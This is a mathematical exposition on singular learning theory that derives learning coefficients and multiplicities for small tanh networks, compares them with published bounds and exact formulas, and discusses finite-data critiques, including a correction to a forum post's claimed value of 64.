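For two tanh units, W₀ is where g₀ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and g₁ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³ are both zero. To use the rules, we need to know that K also behaves like g₀² + g₁². Writing the output weights in terms of g₀ and g₁ gives f(x) = g₀φ₀(x) + g₁φ₁(x), with

φ₁(x) = (tanh(b₂x)/b₂ − tanh(b₁x)/b₁)/(b₂² − b₁²) and φ₀(x) = tanh(b₁x)/b₁ − b₁²φ₁(x).

Both functions have limits where a denominator is zero. For example, at b₁ = b₂ = 0 the limits are x and −x³/3. Neither function is a multiple of the other for any choice of input weights, so the mean square of f lies between two positive multiples of g₀² + g₁² on any bounded region.

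At the nonsingular points of five of the six planes that make up W₀, the gradients of g₀ and g₁ are independent, so u = g₀ and v = g₁ can serve as two of the coordinates. K behaves like u² + v² there, which gives λ = 1 and m = 1. This λ is half the codimension, as in the regular case.

Near the plane B, where both input weights are zero, and away from the other planes, the two equations reduce to u = 0 and b₂³ = 0, with u = g₀ as before. K therefore behaves like u² + b₂⁶, which gives λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3 and m = 1, even though W₀ is smooth at these points of B. When ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the volume near a typical point of B falls by a factor of only 100, compared with 1,000 near a typical point of the plane A, where both output weights are zero.

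The other planes cross A along four lines of singular points. The identity b₁²g₀ − g₁ = a₂b₂(b₁² − b₂²) shows that K behaves like

g₀² + a₂²b₂²(b₁² − b₂²)².

Near (0, 2, 0, 0), the last bracket is close to 4 and g₀ can replace a₁ as a coordinate. This leaves u² + a₂²b₂², so λ = ½ + ½ = 1 and m = 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Near (0, 2, 0, 2), b₁ − b₂ is close to zero instead of b₂. Setting v = b₁ − b₂ gives u² + a₂²v², which has the same λ and m. The remaining two lines follow by symmetry. On all four lines, λ is the same as elsewhere on A, but m is higher.

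The four crossing lines in B do not add a logarithm. Near (3, 0, 0, 0), K behaves like u² + a₂²b₂⁶. Because the exponents 2 and 6 differ, only the 6 counts, so again λ = 2/3 and m = 1. Where B crosses C₊ or C₋, on which the two units cancel, the factor a₁ + a₂ or a₁ − a₂ replaces a₂ and the result is the same.

At the origin, neither g₀ nor g₁ can serve as a coordinate, but a direct count of the volume works. By symmetry, we may assume that |b₂| ≤ |b₁|. Put b₂ = θb₁ and u = a₁ + θa₂. Then g₀ = b₁u, and g₁ is b₁²g₀ − b₁³c with c = a₂θ(1 − θ²). So K is below ε, up to constant factors, when

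|b₁u| < √ε and |b₁³c| < √ε.

For fixed b₁, a₂ and θ, the first condition restricts u to an interval of length 2√ε/|b₁|. The substitution for b₂ multiplies the volume by |b₁|, which cancels the denominator. The second condition restricts b₁ to a range proportional to ε^(1/6)·|c|^(−1/3), and the average of |c|^(−1/3) over a₂ and θ is finite. The total volume is therefore proportional to ε^(1/2 + 1/6) = ε^(2/3), with no logarithmic factor. Where |b₁| is below √ε, the edge of the region shortens the interval for u, but this part has a volume of only order ε. So the origin has λ = 2/3 and m = 1, and its λ is no lower than at its smooth neighbours on B.

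A prior with positive density around the origin therefore has λ = 2/3. If the prior allows input weights only between 1 and 2, it excludes B, and then λ = 1 and m = 2.

### Two units and a one-unit target

For the target α tanh(βx), W₀ has codimension 3. On the eight lines where one unit is idle, away from the crossings, the Fisher matrix has rank 3 and K behaves like u² + v² + w². So λ = 3/2 and m = 1.

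On the four split lines, where both units contribute, K is quadratic in only two directions and grows like η⁴ in the third. Here η is the difference between the input weights (or between their sizes, if the signs are opposite). This gives λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4.

Four of the twelve crossings join two idle-unit lines. At (α, β, 0, 0), for example, the second unit adds approximately a₂b₂x to the output, which small changes to the first unit cannot reproduce. K behaves like u² + v² + a₂²b₂², so λ = 3/2 and m = 2. At the other eight, an idle-unit line meets a split line. Near (α, β, 0, β), K behaves like u² + v² + a₂²η⁴, because separating the input weights has no effect when a₂ is zero. Under the product rule, only the η⁴ factor determines the last term's contribution to λ and m, so λ = 5/4 and m = 1.

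| Network and target | True parameters | K behaves like | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, zero | arms of the cross | u² | 1/2 | 1 |
| | origin | u²v² | 1/2 | 2 |
| One unit, α tanh(βx) | two isolated points | u² + v² | 1 | 1 |
| Two units, zero | typical points of the five planes other than B | u² + v² | 1 | 1 |
| | four crossing lines in A | u² + v²w² | 1 | 2 |
| | typical points of B | u² + v⁶ | 2/3 | 1 |
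| | four crossing lines in B | u² + v²w⁶ | 2/3 | 1 |
| | origin | g₀² + g₁² | 2/3 | 1 |
| Two units, α tanh(βx) | eight idle-unit lines | u² + v² + w² | 3/2 | 1 |
| | four crossings of two idle-unit lines | u² + v² + w²z² | 3/2 | 2 |
| | four split lines | u² + v² + w⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| | eight crossings of an idle-unit line and a split line | u² + v² + w⁴z² | 5/4 | 1 |
| Two units, target that needs both | eight isolated points | u² + v² + w² + z² | 2 | 1 |

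The table's entries for the crossing lines leave out the origin. If the prior covers all the true parameters in the table, a network with two units has λ = 2/3 for the zero function, 5/4 for a one-unit target and 2 for a target that needs both units. With enough data, the network's expected Bayesian error for the zero function is therefore a third of what the regular formula d/(2n) predicts for four weights.

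### What lowers λ

In the table, λ falls below half the codimension only where K grows more slowly than quadratically in some direction away from W₀. This happens at smooth points of B and of the split lines as well as at singular points. A plain crossing, where K is quadratic across both branches, only adds a logarithmic factor to the volume.

λ can fall below its regular value even when W₀ contains no crossing or line. If the model is t·tanh(tx), with one weight t, and the true function is zero, then the only true parameter is t = 0. K grows like t⁴/6 near that point, so λ is ¼ instead of the regular ½.

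Conversely, the shape of W₀ does not determine λ. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, considers one unit whose activation function is a power, giving f(x) = a(bx)^r. For the zero function, W₀ is the same cross for every r, but K is proportional to a²b^(2r). If r = 1, then λ = ½ and m = 2. If r is 2 or more, then λ = 1/(2r) and m = 1, because K is so flat across the line b = 0 that more of the volume where K is small lies near this line than near the other line or the crossing.

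A crossing of branches with different dimensions may not add a logarithm either. A tanh unit with a hidden bias c has K ≈ a²(b² + 3c²)/6 near the origin, where the plane a = 0 meets the line b = c = 0. Lin shows that a product of functions in separate variables takes its λ and m from the factor with the smaller λ, and that the multiplicities add only if the two λ values are equal. Here λ is ½ for a² and 1 for b² + 3c², so K has λ = ½ and m = 1. The line contributes too little volume to affect either value. If the unit also has an output bias, K behaves like s² + a²b², where s is the output at x = 0, and the crossing gives λ = 1 and m = 2.

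For smooth points, Kurumadani derives a formula that puts the loss into numbers. Let d₁ be the codimension of W₀, r the rank of the Fisher matrix, and k the order at which the remaining d₁ − r directions first change the model. If these changes are independent of the first-order ones in every such direction, then

λ = r/2 + (d₁ − r)/(2k).

On B, the three numbers are 2, 1 and 3, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. On the split lines, they are 3, 2 and 2, so λ = 1 + 1/4 = 5/4. If the rank equals the codimension, the second term is zero and λ is half the codimension.

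Graziani's main results make a similar distinction among singularities in the set of functions that a network with power activations can compute. If two sheets of functions cross but the derivative has full rank at every weight setting that produces a function at the crossing, λ and m have the same values as at an ordinary function. The sheets come from different parts of weight space, so W₀ contains no crossing there. If instead the rank drops to r at some weight setting inside the allowed region, λ is at most (d + r)/4, where d is the number of weights minus the dimension of the network's symmetries. Neither result covers functions that a degenerate version of the network can compute.

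### Comparison with general formulas

The smooth-point formula does not apply at crossings, but Kurumadani's 2026 paper gives an upper bound on 2λ that does. The bound is the rank of the Fisher matrix plus the number of items bought in what the paper describes as a shopping problem. For one input and one output, each shelf of the shop holds one item, and the prices are the orders of the terms that the redundant units can add to the output. The shopper's budget is the number of input weights of the redundant units, and the shopper wants as many items as those units have output weights. The shopper buys the cheapest items first and may spend the last of the money on a fraction of an item.

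| Network and target | Point | Fisher rank | Prices | Budget | Items bought | Bound on λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, zero | origin | 0 | 1, 3, 5, … | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two units, zero | origin | 0 | 1, 3, 5, … | 2 | 1 + 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Two units, α tanh(βx) | (α, β, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 3, 5, … | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Two units, α tanh(βx) | (α, β, 0, β) | 2 | 2, 3, 4, … | 1 | 1/2 | 5/4 |

The odd values in the table are the powers in the Taylor series of tanh around zero. In the last row, the redundant unit is at β, where the series has terms of every order. The value 1 is missing because the first unit can produce the first-order change by itself.

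All four bounds equal the values derived above. With a single redundant unit, the bound is always exact, and m is 2 if the available amount is used up exactly when an item is completed. This happens in the first and third rows, as expected. With two redundant units, the proof of equality fails when an input weight is zero or when the two input weights are equal or opposite, so for the zero function the theorem gives only λ ≤ 2/3.

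Aoyagi's exact formula for tanh networks with one input closes this gap. It sorts the hidden units into groups whose input weights are zero, equal or opposite, and λ is the sum of the groups' contributions. Two units with zero input weights contribute 2/3. For the one-unit target, a single unit at β or −β contributes 1, and a redundant unit with any other input weight adds ½, for a total of 3/2. If both units are at β or −β, they contribute 5/4 together, so the redundant unit adds only ¼.

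According to Kurumadani, the lower of the bounds at the two kinds of crossing equals Aoyagi's exact learning coefficient for tanh networks with one input and any number of hidden units. With one output, the crossing on the split line has the lower bound for up to eight redundant units. The two bounds are equal at nine, and with more than nine, the crossing with zero input weights has the lower bound.

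With more inputs, the bound can exceed the learning coefficient. For a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and the zero function as its target, the bound is 2 and the exact learning coefficient is 3/2.

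## Finite data and targets that are only nearly zero

The learning coefficient λ describes the limit in which the amount of data goes to infinity while the target stays fixed. The cross appears only if the target is exactly zero, and hardly any real target is. With a finite amount of data, though, a target close to zero behaves nearly the same as a target of exactly zero.

### A target of one hundredth

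If one tanh unit is fitted to the target τ tanh(x), where τ is small but not zero, W₀ consists of the two points (τ, 1) and (−τ, −1), and λ is 1 instead of ½. On the cross that was W₀ for the zero target, the network still outputs zero, so K there is half the mean square of the new target, about 0.119τ². nK therefore reaches 1 at about 8.4/τ² observations, which is 84,000 for τ = 0.01.

The region where K is below 1/n contains the whole cross until n reaches 84,000 observations. It then splits into two pieces, one around each true parameter, because weights with ab ≤ 0 fit no better than the zero function. No statistical method can do much better than this. Even a test that only has to choose between zero and 0.01·tanh(x) is weak at 10,000 observations, where its rate of correct detections exceeds its rate of false alarms by at most 24 percentage points.

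The classical picture doesn't apply at 84,000 either. The unit can approximate the target with a straight line, when b is tiny and a is large, or with a step, when b is large.

| What the unit computes instead of 0.01·tanh(x) | Lowest K | Observations until nK = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (the cross) | 0.119τ² | 84,000 |
| A step at x = 0 | 0.025τ² | 400,000 |
| A straight line | 0.00059τ² | 17 million |

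Between 84,000 and 17 million observations, the data show that the slope ab is not zero but put no upper limit on a. The plausible weights lie along the curve ab ≈ 0.0084, and only the prior limits how far out they extend. They concentrate in small ellipses around the true parameters only well beyond 17 million observations, and the value λ = 1 applies only once they do.

### Does the crossing itself dominate?

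In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse doubts that crossing points dominate the posterior in practice. He argues that this result depends on infinite data and an analytic loss. In his two-parameter example, a random walk over the low-loss weights visits the most singular point more often than any other single point, but spends most of its time elsewhere.

The one-unit cross allows a check, even with a target of exactly zero. For weights between −1 and 1, the central square where |a| and |b| are at most 0.1 holds about 20% of the region K < 1/n at 84,000 observations, half at about 80 million, and 90% only at about 10⁴⁰. So Skalse is right about this crossing, although the loss here is analytic. The arms of the cross matter at ordinary sample sizes, and their meeting point dominates only in the limit. On the plane B of the two-unit network, the advantage grows like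 a power of n because λ itself is lower, rather than only the logarithmic factor being larger.

### Targets that approach zero as the data grow

With a fixed τ, the target eventually becomes distinguishable from zero as n grows. To study the stage before that, Watanabe and Amari, in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (2002), shrink the target as n grows so that nK at the zero function stays constant at s²/2. The target is hard to distinguish from zero using the data when s is near 0, and easy when s is large.

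Their model is a simplified unit with N input weights,

f(x) = a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)),

where the functions e_j are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The products w_j = ab_j are all that matters for the output, so one could also fit the w_j directly. That would be a regular model, with an expected Bayesian error of N/(2n). In the factored model the error is L/(2n), where L depends on s. At s = 0, L is 1 for every N ≥ 2. For large s it approaches N:

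L ≈ N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/s².

The sign of the correction changes at N = 3. With two input weights, the factored model does worse than the regular one once s exceeds 2.8 (nK above about 3.9). With three, it does worse only for s between 3.8 and 6.8. In the calculations for four to six input weights, it does better at every s, and the large-s formula has the same sign for all higher N. The journal version, *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003), gives the same threshold in N.

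The prior explains much of this. If a has a smooth prior and b has no preferred direction, the vector w has a prior density proportional to 1/|w|^(N−1) near zero. This pulls estimates towards zero, which helps if the true w is zero. It can also help when the true w is some distance from zero, because noise makes the estimated vector too long on average, and the excess grows with N. With two or three input weights, the pull can be too strong.

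The threshold concerns the number of input weights, and the comparison leaves out N = 1, the case of the cross. In that case, the density of w = ab grows only logarithmically as w approaches zero. It is almost flat over the narrow range of w consistent with the data, so a linear unit with one input has the same leading error, 1/(2n), whether its weight is written as w or as ab.

Watanabe and Amari also find that choosing a model by its free energy can conflict with choosing the best predictor. For any fixed s, minimizing the free energy selects the model "always zero" with probability one as n grows. With N = 2 and s = 5, that model has an error of 25/(2n), compared with about 2.04/(2n) for the full model. The free energy of the full model includes a penalty of about ½ log n for its weights, while the expected gain in fit stays at s²/2 = 12.5. Ignoring constants, the penalty exceeds the gain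 only after about 70 billion observations, so this conflict, too, arises mostly in the limit of large n.

### A 128-unit network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob's 2026 forum post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* uses finite data as the basis for a general criticism of singular learning theory (SLT), the usual name for Watanabe's theory. Vaintrob accepts that the theory is correct in the limit of infinite data. But he argues that, even when the target is exactly zero, the limiting behavior appears too late for singularities to explain what people measure in networks of realistic size.

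His example is a tanh network without biases, with one input, 128 hidden units and hence 256 weights. The inputs are normally distributed, so the network's output is a sum of Hermite polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other, and K is half the sum of the squared coefficients. Only odd degrees k occur, because tanh is odd. For random input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients decrease roughly like e^(−π√k). The post attributes this rate to the poles of tanh nearest the real line, at ±iπ/2.

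With n observations, a mode whose squared coefficient is far below 1/n can be ignored. At k = 100 the squared coefficient is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so with up to about 10¹³ observations, at most 50 of the odd modes matter. Each can add at most about ½ to the measured complexity, which Vaintrob writes as λ̂. λ̂ estimates the volume exponent at the scale K ≈ 1/n rather than in the limit.

The number of visible modes grows like (log n)², so he conjectured that λ̂ also grows like (log n)² and the free energy like (log n)³. In the limiting theory, the free energy grows like log n. A sampling experiment agreed with the conjecture, though he warns that such sampling is "notoriously finicky". He expects that λ̂ will climb until it levels off at the true λ, which he puts at 64, and that this would take an astronomical amount of data.

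### The figure 64

The post is wrong to claim that no true parameter has a λ below 64. It gets 64 by setting all output weights to zero, which leaves the 128 input weights free, and counting ½ for each of the remaining 128 directions. That value is correct at a typical point of this kind, but the network's λ is the lowest value at any true parameter, and the plane B already shows for two units that other points can have lower values.

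Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes Aoyagi's exact value for one input, one output and H tanh units. With r the largest integer not above √H,

λ = (H + r² + r)/(4r + 2).

This gives ½ for one unit and 2/3 for two, as before. For 128 units, r is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65, which is less than a tenth of 64. Kurumadani's shopping rule gives the same number at the origin.

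One can find enough volume near the origin to confirm that λ is no larger. Let every input weight be smaller than δ = ε^(1/46), which restricts the weights to a share ε^(128/46) of the volume. The sums gₖ = a₁b₁^(2k+1) + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈^(2k+1) are then at most of order δ^(2k+1). From the power 23 onwards this is √ε or less, so those terms need no further attention. The eleven lower sums have to be below √ε as well, and for each of them this holds for a share of about √ε/δ^(2k+1) of the output weights. Adding up the exponents of ε gives

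128/46 + 11/2 − (1 + 3 + … + 21)/46 = 260/46.

Kurumadani assumes bounded inputs and Watanabe uniform ones on [−1, 1], while the post has normal inputs, for which K need not be analytic. The volume count still gives the same exponent, 260/46, for normal inputs as for uniform ones. The difference between tanh(z) and its Taylor polynomial of degree 21 is at most a constant times |z|²³ for every real z. Bounding the mean of its square requires only that the mean of x⁴⁶ be finite, which it is for a normal distribution (about 2.5 × 10²⁸). So the volume shrinks no faster than with uniform inputs. It also shrinks no more slowly, because the normal density on [−1, 1] is at least 0.48 times the uniform one, and K is therefore at least 0.48 times its value for uniform inputs.

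### What the correction changes

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne, raised the problem with 64 in a comment on the post. Vaintrob accepted the correction and added that Watanabe had told him the same by email. He maintained, however, that the fundamental issue remains.

The predicted plateau at 64 and the sample size derived from it must be dropped, at least for a sampler that can reach the neighbourhood of the origin. The argument about fading modes doesn't use the figure 64, so it can be repeated with the right λ. A complexity of 5.65 needs at least 12 visible modes, the highest of which has k = 23. The table gives the number of observations at which the highest required mode becomes visible, for input weights up to 1. For uniform inputs on [−1, 1], Legendre polynomials replace Hermite polynomials, and the squared coefficients fall by a factor of about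 140 from each odd mode to the next.

| Hidden units | λ | Odd modes needed | Normal inputs | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, with the post's λ | 64 | 128 | 6 × 10²¹ | 10²⁷³ |
| 128, with the correct λ | 5.65 | 12 | 3 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000, with the correct λ | 50 | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹³ |

These are rough lower limits that ignore constant factors, and large output weights could reduce them by several powers of ten. With the correction, this argument no longer implies an astronomical number of observations for the post's own example, where a few million may be enough. For wider networks or uniform inputs, the number is astronomical again. With normal inputs it grows like e^(4.4·H^(1/4)), compared with e^(4.4·√H) if λ were H/2.

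The range of the input weights matters as much. Larger input weights bring the poles of tanh(bx) closer to the real line, so the higher modes fade more slowly. With input weights up to 3, the exponents for normal inputs shrink to a third, and even the first row drops to about 20 million.

Gerraty was willing to believe that the argument works when λ grows with the width, but he objected to the post's claim that it generalises. For a two-layer linear network, and for some ReLU networks, λ doesn't depend on the width. For example, two numbers, p and q, determine the function of the ReLU network without biases, so λ is at most 1 for any number of units, and there is no series of ever fainter modes.

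### Slow limits without singularities

The figure 64 is correct for a different model, in which the input weights stay fixed at random values and training changes only the output weights. Watanabe's 2026 paper compares this model with one that trains both sets of weights. With fixed input weights the model is regular, and for one input and one output its expected error is H/(2n), or 64/n for 128 units. Training the input weights as well reduces this to 5.65/n, even though it doubles the number of trained weights. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, he gets about 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most about 13,737/n with trained ones. He concludes that singularities remain essential in wide networks.

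These values are limits too, and his derivation for the regular model shows how slowly they can arrive. Let ν₁, …, ν_H be the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries E[tanh(b_i x)tanh(b_j x)]. At finite n, with a standard normal prior on the output weights, the error is approximately

(1/(2n))·(nν₁/(nν₁ + 1) + … + nν_H/(nν_H + 1)).

An output direction with eigenvalue ν contributes fully to the coefficient only once n is well above 1/ν. With two units whose input weights are fixed at 1 and ½ and uniform inputs, the eigenvalues are about 0.314 and 0.00014. The limiting coefficient is 1, but at 1,000 observations it is still 0.56, and the second direction reaches half its full contribution only at about 7,000. This model has no singular points and an invertible Fisher matrix, so the delay that Vaintrob describes is not specific to singular learning theory. The coefficient also approaches the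 textbook value d/2 slowly whenever some directions barely change the function.

### Nearly singular targets

In a shorter post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob raises a second objection, which doesn't involve λ = 64 or the tanh network. He points out that almost any small mismatch between the network and the target destroys the singularities, and the infinite-data prediction then becomes the regular one. The target 0.01·tanh(x) is an example, since λ is 1 there however small τ is.

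He gives a larger example in which the product of two matrices must equal a given matrix. The singular theory applies if some of that matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) are exactly zero and the others are large enough to detect from the data. In trained networks, he notes, most of the singular values instead fall off gradually, roughly like i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5) for the i-th. The target then behaves as if it had many values of τ, each becoming detectable at a sample size of around 1/τ². At any n, some of them are close to the threshold, so treating every value as either zero or clearly nonzero gives the wrong free energy.

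With a single τ there is a wide gap, and below 84,000 observations the exact cross approximates the plausible weights well even though it is not in W₀. Vaintrob allows for this, as he expects singularities to matter in realistic networks at fairly coarse levels of precision and in small parts of the model, after one has accounted for the fading modes.
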